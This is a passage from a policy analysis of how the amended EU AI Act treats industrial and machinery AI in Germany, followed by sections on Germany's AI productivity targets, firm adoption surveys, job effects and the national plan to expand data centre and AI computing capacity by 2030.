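A new Article 6(1a) excludes AI used solely for "non-safety related aspects" of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Recital 7 describes this exclusion in similar words but omits the exception in Article 6(1b), under which AI is a safety component if its failure "would endanger health and safety". Under that exception, the energy-saving combustion software in the Commission's gas appliance example is still a safety component.

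The main change concerns property, which Article 6(1b) does not mention. An optimisation program that could wreck a machine without hurting anyone now appears to fall outside the definition. This is not completely certain, because Article 3(14) refers to the "health and safety of persons or property", and a lawyer could argue that property can be unsafe too. Otherwise the definition is only modestly narrower, because the Commission interpreted the original in much the same way in its draft guidelines.

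In Social Europe, Claes-Mikael Ståhl and Giulio Romani of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) warned that narrowing the law further could exclude critical systems such as AI-supported braking. The present text does not exclude emergency braking, since its purpose is to prevent injury.

Two other provisions concern the second condition for high-risk status, that the product must need a third-party assessment. Under Article 6(1c), assessments do not count if they are needed only because of other risks, such as radio interference. This helps the maker of a wireless device with AI in it that is otherwise harmless. The amended Article 43(3) explicitly states that manufacturers keep the option of following harmonised standards when their products contain high-risk AI, which strengthens the Commission's reading of the second condition. Article 43(3) applies directly only to Section A,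 but Article 6(1) has the same wording for both sections, so this reading probably holds for presses and saws as well.

### The products that stayed in Section A

For medical devices, toys, lifts and the rest, the AI Act's high-risk requirements will apply directly from 2 August 2028. Article 2(13) allows the Commission to limit a requirement in particular cases, but only if the product law offers at least as much protection and the limitation does not lower the overall level of protection. The Commission must adopt rules by 2 August 2027 specifying which systems benefit, which duties it limits, and under what conditions.

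Early reports of the May deal described these rules as implementing acts because the Council's Presidency had proposed that form during the talks, but recital 5 and Article 2(13) provide for delegated acts. An industry comment in the German parliament's Lobbyregister called the Presidency's proposal surprising, because the Council would have had very limited power to stop implementing acts. Under Article 2(13), either Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act within three months, or six if one of them asks for more time, which makes delegated acts the better choice for deciding how far to relax a safety law.

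The mechanism may bring little relief at first. When TÜV AI.Lab examined the twelve laws then in Section A, it found AI-specific requirements in only one, presumably the Machinery Regulation, which is no longer in that section. The Commission will struggle to find rules in the toy or lift laws that match the AI Act's rules on training data. Relief is more plausible for medical devices, because the law there already has demanding rules on quality management and monitoring after the sale. In August the Bavarian business association vbw advised companies not to count on relief in advance. Its *Handlungshilfe zum Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) warns that the product law brings relief only where a delegated act expressly provides for it.

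Manufacturers covered by Section A get some practical help. The Commission must publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on combining the AI Act's risk and quality management with existing systems. It must also ask the European standards bodies for standards that help firms comply with both the AI Act and product law. A testing body that needs approval under both can submit a single application if the product law provides for it. Existing testing bodies may assess AI under a temporary arrangement, but must apply for full designation by 28 January 2028.

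The industry complained that too little was exempted. ZVEI had named three laws as particularly important candidates for Section B: those on machinery, radio equipment and medical devices. Only the machinery law moved there. For radio equipment, Article 6(1c) removes some products from the high-risk class altogether. Makers of medical devices have the most reason to be disappointed, because they got only the prospect of a delegated act. However, an assessment published on 31 July by the Northern Ireland Assembly, whose region still follows EU product rules after Brexit, describes the law as "well received by industry".

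### The four factory systems under the new rules

| System | High-risk? | Source of its AI requirements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wear detection on an ordinary pump or conveyor | No, as before | No high-risk requirements |
| Wear detection that stops a workshop lift from dropping a car | Yes | Machinery law, by 2 August 2028 |
| Camera that sorts scratched casings | No, as before | No high-risk requirements |
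| Robot stop that keeps learning in use | Yes | Machinery law: some rules from January 2027, the rest by August 2028 |
| Robot stop with a fixed model, sold separately | Yes, in the Commission's view | Machinery law, by 2 August 2028 |
| Robot stop with a fixed model, built into the robot by its maker | Apparently not | Only the Machinery Regulation's general rules |
| Program that allocates shifts and rates workers | Yes | AI Act, from 2 December 2027 |

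The new definition removes most of the doubt about wear-detection software where a failure, such as a seized bearing, would ruin a machine but injure nobody. Much now depends on the product. A workshop lift for cars is a machine, so software that monitors its wear moves to Section B. A passenger lift in the same building comes under the lift law, so if its maker uses similar software to prevent a fall, that software must comply with the AI Act directly.

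The express exclusion of quality control covers the sorting camera, at least when it looks for scratches. The position of a camera that inspects brake discs is less clear, because Article 6(1b) refers to AI whose failure would endanger health and safety, without specifying whose or where. A strict official might include the drivers of the finished cars. Even then, the camera would not count as high-risk, since the sorting machine it is part of normally needs no third-party assessment.

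Under the amended law, the status of a fixed model used in a robot stop still depends on whether its maker sells it separately. The Commission cannot correct this anomaly in the delegated act, because its mandate covers only systems that are already high-risk under Article 6(1).

The amended law changes only the deadline for the shift program. Its provider has another sixteen months before it must meet the full set of requirements.

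### Compared with a full exemption

The amended law exempts much less than Merz's April wording would have. Taken literally, that wording would have removed AI in factories from the AI Act, including shift programs, without requiring equivalent rules elsewhere. Under the amended law, if the Commission carries out its instructions, the maker of a safety camera will still have to test its training data, keep logs, run a quality system and report serious accidents. Merz later said Germany had pressed to "largely exempt" machines from the AI Act, which is accurate about which law contains the rules but misleading about how many there will be.

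The relief that looks permanent covers the factory's own duties, the AI Act's fines and probably any high-risk duties for optimisation software that endangers only property.

The change that affects the most factories is to Article 4, which concerns staff knowledge of AI rather than machines. Companies previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff understood AI sufficiently. Now they must take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level. This applies even to a plant that uses AI only to plan production, which the high-risk rules never covered. The change attracted little attention compared with the dispute over Annex I.

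### Is there a safety gap until 2028?

Ståhl and Romani wrote in August that the law had put workers' safeguards in a "two-year limbo". They argued that current machinery law has no AI-specific obligations equivalent to those in the AI Act, and that nobody knows how completely the Commission will transfer the Act's obligations.

Two years overstates what workers lose. They lose nothing in the first year, because the original rules for AI in products were not due to begin until 2 August 2027. The research institute Fraunhofer IPA had been preparing companies for that date in a project with 15 firms, described on the science news service idw. The second year, from August 2027 to August 2028, results from the general postponement. The same delay applies to lifts and toys, which stayed in Section A. If machinery had stayed there too, its high-risk duties would also have begun in August 2028.

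The Machinery Regulation, including its own rules on AI, will apply throughout that year. The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), the draft minutes of an April meeting, confirms that a notified body will have to assess safety systems with self-evolving behaviour.

In 2025 several manufacturers' associations asked for a delay of at least 24 months to the Machinery Regulation's provisions on self-evolving AI, according to *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, an article by IBF Solutions, a supplier of machine safety software. In its reply, ETUC itself called assessment by a notified body "of crucial importance" for machines that use AI as a safety function. That reply is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that machinery law leaves AI safety functions largely unregulated. By March 2026 the associations had dropped their request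 to delay the AI provisions and were asking only for more time on cybersecurity.

The confederation is right about training data. For a year from August 2027, makers of new person detectors will not have to meet the detailed data rules that the original law would have imposed. This will probably affect few products, because the original law also exempted models already on sale, but a worker can be badly hurt if a detector fails to recognise them.

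The more serious risk begins in August 2028. According to Recital 42, the deadline is meant to avoid "a legal gap", but the law contains no fallback if the Commission misses it. Machines would not return to Section A, so manufacturers would have to meet only the Machinery Regulation's existing rules during the delay. A delay is realistic, because the Commission was more than three months late with its guidelines on high-risk AI. Ståhl and Romani asked for a clear timetable with concrete milestones, which would be a sensible precaution and would also help manufacturers.

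### Progress on the delegated act and the standards

According to Ståhl and Romani, the Commission had begun work on amending the Machinery Regulation by August. In the same month, vbw noted that the Commission had not yet adopted the delegated acts.

The standards are further behind. On 20 January 2025, the Commission requested new machinery standards, including standards for AI-powered safety features (European Commission, *MEG meeting minutes*, 2025). The most urgent were due a year later. But the machinery standards for AI are supposed to build on the general standards for the AI Act, which were also late. In August 2026, EUROGIP found that no harmonised standard for AI was yet available under the Machinery Regulation.

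At the April meeting, officials and industry representatives discussed a review of around 670 existing machinery standards. The Commission plans to add restrictions where an old standard does not cover new requirements, such as those on AI. Participants worried about partial coverage and noted that guidance on AI was still pending. A working group is writing a non-binding guide to the regulation, which will include a part on AI.

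Under the amending law, a system that follows the AI Act's standards will count as meeting the AI requirements in machinery law until machinery has its own AI standards. This will be useful once the AI Act's standards exist, but standards bodies were still writing them in late November, when the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about the process. In the meantime, the lawyers Ahmadi and Haas advise manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and, to limit their liability, on the state of science and technology.

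The maker of a separately sold safety camera therefore now faces, under machinery law, the same problem that industry complained about in spring. The April minutes confirm that the company must go to a notified body unless harmonised standards cover all the relevant requirements.

For many machine builders, the machinery law's cybersecurity rules are a more pressing concern. From 2027, connected machines must be secure when they leave the factory, as Ciupek (2026) reminded German engineers in November in *Wenn KI die Fabrik öffnet*. The associations that wanted a delay put the cost of the rules at more than €1 million for each platform architecture, and at up to €5 million extra for some manufacturers. These are lobbying figures, like the €600,000 for the AI Act, but they concern a law that applies to far more machines. In April the Commission did not expect to postpone the rules, and the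 amended AI Act does not change them.

### Who supervises in Germany

Germany's implementing law of June 2026 makes the Federal Network Agency the main supervisor for the AI Act, so a company that sells or uses a shift program will normally deal with that agency. The market surveillance offices of the 16 federal states remain responsible for machine safety and will also enforce the new AI requirements once the Commission adds them to machinery law.

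The state offices would have had to examine safety cameras even without the move to Section B, because the AI Act generally leaves product AI with the authorities that already supervise the product. They will now do so under one law, but they will still need staff who can tell whether a set of training images includes enough workers crouching behind boxes.

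## Germany's productivity goal and what AI can contribute

Merz predicted in Hannover that AI would make industry more productive, but he didn't say by how much, so nobody can check the prediction later. The government has set numerical targets for AI in a separate programme, the High-Tech Agenda Germany, but none for productivity.

### The targets in the High-Tech Agenda

The cabinet adopted the agenda on 30 July 2025. It concentrates federal research funding on six technologies, including AI, microelectronics and nuclear fusion. At the launch event that October, Merz (2025) admitted in *Rede von Bundeskanzler Friedrich Merz zum Auftakt der Hightech-Agenda Deutschland* that Germany had for many years grown more slowly than it could. The speech's only economic target was for business and the state to spend at least 3.5 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) on research and development by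 2030. According to a paper printed by the Bundestag, the share has stagnated at around 3.1 per cent. Reaching the target would not guarantee more output per hour, and Merz said that Germany's weakness lay in turning research into products.

The research ministry set out the AI targets in a roadmap in May 2026, a month after the Hannover speech. The first goal in Hightech Agenda Deutschland's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) is to generate 10 per cent of economic output "AI-based" by 2030, to raise labour productivity, and to make AI an important tool in central fields of research and application. The ministry does not define "AI-based" or state by how much productivity should rise. Eight milestones follow, of which these matter most to manufacturers:

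| Milestone | Deadline | How the ministry would measure it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 100 model examples of AI moving from research into use | 2028 | Number of examples |
| AI in the core processes of more than half of small and medium-sized manufacturers | 2029 | Share of these firms |
| Four times as many AI start-ups as in 2025 | 2030 | Number of start-ups, with a target of 4,000 |
| Germany as a lead market for industrial AI | 2030 | Market share, with no target figure |

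None of the eight milestones measures labour productivity or the 10 per cent share. The ministry says it still has to work out how to measure the roadmap's effects, and that all federal measures depend on available funds.

The milestone for smaller manufacturers is the most useful one for judging the government because it is specific and has a date, but it is also ambitious. *Künstliche Intelligenz im Mittelstand* (Zimmermann 2026), a study for the state development bank KfW, found that 20 per cent of small and medium-sized firms use at least one AI technology. That figure covers all sectors and any kind of use, while the milestone requires AI in a manufacturer's core processes. The current share is therefore probably below 20 per cent, and the government has three years to raise it above 50.

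### Why an AI share does not measure productivity

The 10 per cent target could be almost impossible to reach or already met, depending on what the ministry decides to count. A tenth of Germany's annual GDP of about €4.5 trillion is about €450 billion. If only sales of AI products count, Germany will almost certainly miss the target. The roadmap cites a forecast by the data company Statista that the German AI market will reach €53 billion in 2032, less than an eighth of the €450 billion needed, and much of this money will go to American suppliers. If the entire output of every firm that uses AI counts, Germany has already passed 10 per cent, since more than a third of firms with at least ten employees now use it.

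Under either definition, the share could rise without anyone producing more per hour. Suppose a pump manufacturer starts using a chatbot to write its quotations. Under the broad definition, all its output becomes AI-based, even if its employees make no more pumps per hour than before. Productivity can also rise without the share rising. A small program that shortens the changeover between two products may save hundreds of hours a year, but a statistician might never classify it as AI.

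Labour productivity is inflation-adjusted economic output per hour worked. For Germany, economists often measure output per hour rather than per worker because so many Germans work part-time. Productivity can rise when people get better machines or software, or when unproductive firms close. It often falls in a recession because firms keep skilled staff who have too little to do. A change over one or two years is therefore weak evidence of a technology's effect on productivity.

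Germany's recent productivity record is poor. In the national accounts, price-adjusted GDP in 2025 was roughly back at its 2019 level, and Germans worked slightly fewer hours. Output per hour therefore grew by perhaps 2 per cent in six years, or about 0.3 per cent a year. The problem is partly European. According to the Bundestag paper, labour productivity has grown much more slowly in Europe than in the United States since the early 2000s.

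From such a low base, half a percentage point more per year would be a big improvement. An average hour of work in Germany yields about €70 of output. At 0.3 per cent annual growth, it would yield €70.84 after four years, in 2030. At 0.8 per cent, it would yield €72.27. The difference is about €1.40 per hour, or 2 per cent. Germans work roughly 61 billion hours a year, so the extra output would come to nearly €90 billion a year by 2030.

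Industry cannot easily produce the extra half point by itself. Manufacturing accounts for about a fifth of the German economy, so its productivity would have to grow by an additional 2.5 points every year. Most of any AI boost to national productivity will have to come from offices, shops, hospitals and public authorities, and Merz's pledge on industrial AI did not cover these.

### How many firms use AI

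German firms are adopting AI quickly. The share of firms with at least ten employees that use AI rose from 26 per cent in 2025 to 37 per cent in 2026, according to *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), a late-November release by the Federal Statistical Office (Destatis). Germany was already ahead of the EU average in 2025, which was 20 per cent (Statistik Austria, 2026).

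Other surveys give very different results. The digital industry association Bitkom found for the first time that a majority of companies use AI (*Erstmals nutzt die Mehrheit der Unternehmen KI*, 2026). The Munich economic research institute ifo also found a majority, according to Wessollek's *Mehr als die Hälfte der Unternehmen arbeitet laut Umfrage mit KI* (2026). The news item *Unternehmen mit KI-Nutzung jetzt in der Mehrheit* (2026) gives an exact figure published the same day. The Institute for Employment Research (IAB), part of the Federal Employment Agency, surveys establishments, so a company with three plants can count three times. IAB (2026) counted only generative AI, which produces text, images or program code. The junge Welt article uses the Cisco figure.

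| Source | Who counts | Share using AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zimmermann, July 2026 | Small and medium-sized firms | 20% |
| IAB, for 2025 | Establishments using generative AI | Almost 25% |
| Destatis, for 2026 | Firms with at least ten employees | 37% |
| Bitkom, undated | Industrial firms | 40% |
| *Unternehmen mit KI-Nutzung jetzt in der Mehrheit*, June 2026 | Firms with AI in their business processes | 54.5% |
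| Bitkom, September 2026 | Firms | 57% |
| Cisco, April 2026 | Industrial firms using AI in production | 65% |

These figures differ partly because larger firms use AI more often, so a survey that includes many tiny businesses produces a lower figure. The wording of the question also matters, because managers may disagree about whether a translation program counts as AI. The official figure is best for tracking change, since the statistical office asks a large sample much the same question each year.

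Cisco's figure of 65 per cent is the least reliable. Cisco has a commercial interest, and the *junge Welt* report gives neither the sample nor the method. Bitkom, whose members also profit from digitalisation, found that only 40 per cent of industrial firms use AI and another 38 per cent plan to. Together these make 78 per cent, so a survey that counted some pilot projects as use could easily reach 65. The industrial firms in Cisco's survey also said they expected higher productivity and lower costs, but that doesn't show that AI has delivered either.

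How firms use AI matters more than how many use it. Among the smaller firms in Zimmermann's study, the most common uses are generating text (14 per cent) and recognising text (10 per cent). Most establishments in the IAB survey use common, freely available tools, and only a small proportion train models on their own data. These common tools can save an engineer time on a quotation or a manual, but they are very different from the predictive maintenance and AI-guided robots on show in Hannover. The rapid rise in adoption is therefore not evidence that German production lines have changed as quickly.

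### What forecasters expect

The largest estimate of productivity gains in the government's roadmap comes from IW Consult, a subsidiary of the employer-funded German Economic Institute. IW Consult estimates that AI could add €440 billion to gross value added (roughly GDP before taxes on products) in 2034, with €330 billion coming from higher productivity and €110 billion from AI innovation. The productivity part equals about 8 per cent of today's value added of about €4 trillion, or nearly one percentage point of extra growth a year over eight years. These figures are what the economy could gain under favourable conditions, and firms may not realise all of it.

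The ministry presents this number as the top of a range that starts with Statista's €53 billion. The two are not comparable, because Statista's figure is the money customers will spend on AI, while the ministry's upper figure is the value the whole economy could create with it. A company might pay €10,000 for a program that saves it €100,000, or that saves it nothing. A third figure in the roadmap, €660 billion by 2030, is the worldwide market for AI and other digital products that the consultancy BCG thinks German suppliers could serve. It has no direct bearing on the hourly output of German factory workers.

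In a more cautious scenario published in November 2025, the IAB and two partner institutes estimated that wider use of AI could raise German economic growth by an average of 0.8 percentage points a year over 15 years. That would be more than the half point in the calculation above, but it is an average over a much longer period, and new technology usually contributes less in the early years. The economist Daron Acemoglu was more sceptical. He estimated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity (the part of output growth that more labour and capital cannot explain) in the United States by less than 1 per cent over ten years. His estimate relied on early experiments with much weaker models and is probably too low for the systems available now.

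The digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, was far more optimistic at the fair. In *Rede des Bundesministers für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung, Dr. Karsten Wildberger* (Wildberger, 2026), he called AI the lever of the decade and said that agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, already made tenfold efficiency gains possible in software development. Even if that is true of every programmer in the country, a manufacturer gains much less. Suppose programming takes up 5 per cent of a machine builder's working hours. Doing it ten times faster saves 4.5 per cent of all hours, while the other 95 per cent of the work takes as long as before, so the firm's output per hour rises by just under 5 per cent. That would be a very good result for one technology. Wildberger gave no figure for his other industrial example, models that predict machine failures.

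### What happened in factories that adopted AI

The best evidence on manufacturing comes from the United States. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses Census Bureau data on tens of thousands of manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. After factories introduced AI, they at first became less productive and less profitable. In the simplest comparison, productivity fell by a little over one percentage point. The estimated loss was many times larger once the economists accounted for firms with the most to gain adopting AI first. Because the estimate changes so much with the method, it is a good guide to the direction of the effect but a poor one to its size.

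The economists call this pattern a J-curve, because performance dips before it rises. Upheaval in production may explain the dip, since factories that took up AI had more half-finished goods waiting between production steps, bought more robots and cut staff. Older factories had the largest losses, about a third of which occurred because they gave up established management routines, such as tracking performance against targets. Plants that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster than others if they survived, so the gains look larger than they would if failed plants were counted.

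A German study by Czarnitzki, Fernández and Rammer, *Artificial Intelligence and Firm-Level Productivity* (2023), is more encouraging. It surveyed data on several thousand German firms, in services as well as manufacturing, and found that those using AI were more productive. More productive firms may be more likely to buy AI in the first place, but the result held when the economists used a statistical method meant to isolate AI's effect. The data predate ChatGPT, as most of the American data do. Today's systems can do far more and often need less preparation, so the gains may be larger and the dip shorter, though rebuilding a production line will still take time.

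The J-curve makes 2030 an awkward target year. If the government gets half of all smaller manufacturers to put AI into their core processes by 2029, many of them will be in the dip in 2030. Productivity figures for that year could therefore be disappointing even if the policy is working.

### From looser rules to higher productivity

In his speech, Merz assumed that looser rules would lead more firms to adopt AI, and that these firms would then produce more per hour. Wildberger said so more directly the next day. He called "complexity that we have built up ourselves" the biggest brake and said that companies that wanted to grow often failed because of government offices, not the market. He added that the Council's position on the AI omnibus did not go far enough. Yet the figures in his own speech are partly at odds with his view of what holds companies back. Nearly 3,600 start-ups were founded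 in Germany in 2025, 29 per cent more than the year before by his account, and almost a third of them build on AI.

Evidence for the first step, that the rules affect AI adoption, is weak. Firms adopted AI faster than ever in 2026, although for most of the time they were deciding, the AI Act's high-risk rules were still due to begin that August. In October, almost 90 per cent of establishments without AI saw no possible use for it, according to IAB's *Fast 90 Prozent der Betriebe ohne KI-Nutzung sehen keine Anwendungsmöglichkeiten* (2026). But in Baden-Württemberg, a centre of German engineering, Gasparro and Wiemann (2026) list legal uncertainty among the further reasons for not using AI, alongside lack of knowledge and poor fit with existing structures.

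Austrian figures allow a rough estimate of how many firms the law might deter from using AI. According to Statistik Austria, 77 per cent of firms without AI had never considered using it. Of those that had, 11 per cent named legal uncertainty as a reason for not using it, or about 2.5 per cent of all firms without AI. Some of them will have had copyright or data protection in mind, and German firms may differ, but the figure still gives a useful order of magnitude.

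A good reply is that such surveys cover the wrong firms, because the AI Act's high-risk duties fall mainly on the makers of AI products. If a manufacturer drops a safety camera because of the rules, managers at a factory that might have bought it never learn that it could have existed, and they answer in a survey that they see no use for AI. Hacker and colleagues found in interviews that some companies do avoid high-risk AI for legal reasons. The effect is therefore real, but limited to the small group of products that the high-risk rules covered.

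Even generous assumptions about this step produce a modest gain. Suppose that looser rules led an extra 5 per cent of manufacturers to use AI, and that each of them became 10 per cent more productive. Manufacturing productivity would rise by half a per cent. Since manufacturing is a fifth of the economy, national productivity would get a one-time rise of 0.1 per cent, whereas an extra half point of growth a year would add 2 per cent by 2030. The percentages assumed for manufacturers are invented, and higher ones could be defended, but they would have to be very much higher for the exemption to be important for national productivity.

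The evidence is stronger for the second step, from adoption to productivity, though the American data show that the gains come with a delay. This step also depends on conditions that an exemption does not create. In the roadmap, the research ministry calls data the current bottleneck and writes that AI raises productivity only if firms also train their employees. It hopes to win market share with AI that complies with the AI Act, and plans test centres by 2028 to show that the law is workable. The ministry did not reject Merz's case, since it also supports simpler risk and quality management for regulated industries, but it gave regulation much less weight as an explanation than Wildberger had at the fair.

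An earlier KfW study from February (Zimmermann, 2026) also found that firms with research, innovation and digitalisation projects use AI more than others. Firms with no graduates on staff and no innovation of any kind are much less likely to use it. Changing the law does not give such a firm an engineer who could train a model on its machine data, and the government's advice centres for smaller companies may well help it more.

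### The fear for jobs

Higher productivity can mean more output or fewer workers. If a plant with 100 employees becomes 2 per cent more productive, it can build 102 machines instead of 100, or build 100 with 98 people. Measured productivity rises by the same amount in both cases. Merz's emphasis on lower costs makes the second outcome harder to dismiss, because wages are a large part of a German manufacturer's costs and saving working hours is the most direct way for AI to reduce them.

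The effect on jobs depends largely on demand. If lower costs allow the plant to cut its prices and win orders from abroad, it may need all 100 employees or more. German manufacturers faced weak demand and high energy costs in 2026, so many would probably use at least part of the gain to cut jobs. In the short run, the American factories that adopted AI cut jobs while their productivity also fell, which left both employees and owners worse off.

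The IAB scenario of November 2025 is more reassuring for the economy as a whole. The institutes expected total employment to stay about the same, while around 1.6 million jobs would disappear or be created. A stable total does not help a machine operator in Saxony who loses their job while a software firm in Munich hires. The institutes also assumed gradual change over 15 years, but AI has advanced faster since November 2025 than most forecasters expected. If firms adopt it faster too, workers will have less time to retrain.

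Germany's ageing population is one advantage here. The ministry argues in the roadmap that AI can help make up for the shrinking number of workers. When a plant cannot replace the people who retire, a program that does part of their work threatens nobody's job. This will apply to many skilled trades, but the argument is less convincing for office staff and for regions where the main employer is cutting back. The ministry also expects almost every job in Germany to have some connection to AI by 2030, but it does not estimate how many jobs will be lost.

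In September, one in three companies told Bitkom that AI threatened their survival. When a company loses its customers to a competitor with better AI, its employees lose their jobs even if their plant never installed an AI system. Refusing the technology would therefore not protect them, which supports Merz's argument that Germans can no longer choose whether to have it.

Merz was less careful when he promised that production, jobs and prosperity could all be preserved. Six months earlier, at the launch of the High-Tech Agenda, he had praised the economist Joseph Schumpeter's idea of "creative destruction", in which new products and methods replace old ones, and said Germany had a lot of catching up to do on it. A government that wants this process can help the people who lose out, but it cannot promise that every existing job will survive.

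The objection is weaker against the exemption itself. The programs most likely to replace workers, such as those that write texts, plan production or process orders, were never classed as high-risk under the AI Act, so firms could have introduced them under the old law too. The act also does not limit job cuts.

Employees have more influence through works councils and training. Gasparro and Wiemann found that establishments in Baden-Württemberg with a works council use AI more often than those without. Larger establishments are more likely both to have a works council and to use AI, so this does not prove that works councils encourage AI, but they evidently do not prevent its use. The government wants 65 per cent of people in Germany to take part in further education by 2030, 11 percentage points above the rate when it set the target.

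## The plan to quadruple AI computing capacity by 2030

On 18 March 2026, a month before Merz spoke in Hannover, his cabinet adopted the federal government's (Bundesregierung) data centre strategy, *Rechenzentrumsstrategie* (2026). The government wants to at least double the connected capacity of all German data centres from its 2025 level by 2030, and at least quadruple the part that serves AI and high-performance computing (HPC), which uses supercomputers for jobs such as simulating a car crash.

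The law firm Morgan Lewis' summary, *German Government Adopts National Data Center Strategy* (2026), calls the strategy a "non-binding policy framework". Private companies will build nearly all the new capacity, and the government can only make building easier or cheaper for them.

### The 28 measures

The government wants to start all 28 measures within a year of adopting the strategy. Ten of them cover energy and sustainability, and the most urgent of these deal with grid connections. Data centres compete for connections with electrified factories, large heat pumps and, above all, battery storage. The four companies that run the long-distance grid have received applications for hundreds of gigawatts of batteries, many times what Germany could use. The government plans to propose new rules for allocating connections, including reservations that depend on a project's progress. It also wants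 standard contracts for flexible connections, which would let a data centre start with less power than it needs and draw more as the grid expands. On prices, it will ask the European Commission to let data centres receive the compensation for carbon costs that some energy-intensive industries get.

The six measures on sites and land include a plan to designate preferred areas, such as former power stations and mines, and a review of how to speed up permits. In another measure, the government promised only to examine a different formula for dividing a company's trade tax among municipalities. German municipalities normally share this tax according to the wages the company pays in each place, so a data centre with few employees brings its host little money. *Trotz Kritik am Energieverbrauch* (2026), from the digital association Bitkom, reports that the cabinet had adopted a reform by early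 September. In Bitkom's survey, 66 per cent of people were positive about a new data centre where they live, although 88 per cent thought data centres use too much energy.

The remaining twelve measures concern technology and sovereignty, meaning less dependence on foreign suppliers. The government wants at least one of the EU's planned AI "gigafactories" (very large computing centres) in Germany. It also plans more AI capacity for universities, support for European chip development, and a cloud platform for public authorities.

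Bitkom complained that the strategy was too often vague, and the wording supports this. In many measures, the government promises to propose, examine or campaign for something, and others depend on the EU, the federal states or the grid companies. All extra federal spending is subject to available funds. The internet industry association eco (2026) welcomed the targets but said that electricity prices and investment conditions remained unresolved.

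### What a megawatt measures

Connected capacity excludes the power for cooling and does not measure how many calculations the computers perform. Bitkom's *Rechenzentren in Deutschland* (2025), a study by the Borderstep Institute, cites research showing that standard servers became 26 per cent more energy-efficient each year from 2017 to 2022. If AI hardware improved at the same rate, a megawatt of new equipment in 2030 would do about three times as much work as a megawatt bought in 2025. Four times the power could then bring more than twelve times the computing, if operators also replaced their old machines.

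Deutsche Telekom's industrial AI cloud in Munich, which it built with the American chip company Nvidia, shows how far measures of computing power and electrical capacity can differ. Telekom said the centre would increase Germany's AI computing power by about 50 per cent. Its roughly 10,000 Nvidia chips need perhaps 15 to 20 megawatts, since a recent AI chip draws around 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server. That is only 3 or 4 per cent of the capacity that German data centres already devoted to AI and high-performance computing.

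The Left party asked the government whether it had a better measure. In its reply of 31 July, *Monitoring des Ausbaus von Rechenkapazität* (Bundesregierung, 2026), the government said it had deliberately chosen connected capacity because this is the internationally accepted measure and allows the best comparison. That is a fair defence, since operators know and publish their megawatts, while the number of useful calculations depends on the chip, the software and the task. Megawatts are also the right unit for planning a power line, but they are a poor guide to what a manufacturer can do with the computers.

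### The baseline and the growth it requires

A chart published by Bitkom (2025) shows 530 megawatts of capacity for AI and high-performance computing combined in Germany in 2025. Borderstep calculated the figure with a model of the German market instead of metering each site. According to the study, nobody has data on how much AI equipment the big international cloud companies run in Germany.

The figure of 530 megawatts also conflicts with the text of the same study, which puts the share of AI and HPC at 15 per cent of 2,980 megawatts. That is 447 megawatts, whereas 530 would be nearly 18 per cent. The government repeats the 15 per cent in the strategy but converts it to "just under 500" megawatts. A footnote in the strategy gives a far higher estimate by the consultancy Deloitte, which counted every data centre that could in principle run AI.

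| Baseline for 2025 | Megawatts | Four times as much |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 per cent of total capacity | 447 | 1,788 |
| Bitkom's chart | 530 | 2,120 |
| Deloitte, all AI-capable centres | 1,600 | 6,400 |

The government considers Borderstep's estimate the most reliable, so the target is probably about 2,000 megawatts. But the strategy sometimes refers to AI and high-performance computing and sometimes to AI alone, so people could disagree about whether the target has been met.

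Quadrupling capacity from 530 megawatts means adding 1,590 megawatts, which requires growth of about 32 per cent a year for five years. At that rate Germany would add about 170 megawatts in 2026 and more than 500 in 2030. According to the chart, AI and HPC used about 300 megawatts in 2020, so they grew by only 12 per cent a year up to 2025.

The government's AI target is roughly where the market was already heading. In a study published in November 2025, before the strategy existed, Borderstep forecast 2,020 megawatts for AI and HPC in 2030. That is more than four times the lowest baseline and only 100 megawatts below four times the chart's figure. The government may still need its measures to reach the target, since Borderstep warned that a shortage of grid connections could slow growth.

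The lesser-known target of doubling total capacity is harder to meet. It requires 5,960 megawatts, but Borderstep expects about 5,040. Growth would have to average almost 15 per cent a year, compared with 9 per cent in 2025.

The government will report each year on its measures, but it does not plan to check computing capacity until the end of the parliamentary term, normally in early 2029. If Germany is behind by then, it will have little time to catch up, because a large data centre can easily take more than a year to build and connect.

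### How much electricity it would use

A data centre rarely uses all its connected capacity. If the computers in 2,120 megawatts of AI and HPC centres ran at an average load of 70 per cent, they would use 13 terawatt-hours (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours) a year:

2,120 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.7 = 13.0 million MWh

In the average German data centre, cooling and other building equipment add 43 per cent to the electricity used by the computing equipment, which would bring the total to 18.6 TWh. New centres should be more efficient. With an overhead of 20 per cent, the total would be 15.6 TWh, still almost three quarters of the 21.3 TWh that all German data centres used in 2025.

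In its July reply, the government quoted a forecast of 31 TWh for all data centres in 2030, which is hard to reconcile with its own target. At 2025 rates of use, doubling capacity would double consumption to nearly 43 TWh. Better cooling could save several terawatt-hours, but probably not the twelve needed to match the forecast. The forecast comes from a report published in January 2025, fourteen months before the government adopted the targets, so it is most likely out of date. Planners who rely on it could underestimate how much power the strategy requires.

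### The projects by December 2026

The government has no complete list of the data centres that companies are planning or building. It knows more about some projects than the public does, but treats this as confidential. These are the main projects with a known size:

| Project | Size | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Telekom and Nvidia, Munich | About 10,000 chips, perhaps 15 to 20 MW | Opened in February 2026 |
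| Schwarz Group, Lübbenau (Brandenburg) | 200 MW at first | Due to start at the end of 2027 |
| Nierstein (Rhineland-Palatinate) | 480 MW | Planned in 2025, with building to begin in 2026 |
| Dummerstorf (Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania) | About 1,000 MW | Under discussion in 2025 |
| EU gigafactory | About 100,000 chips, perhaps 150 to 200 MW | No call for bids by the end of July 2026 |

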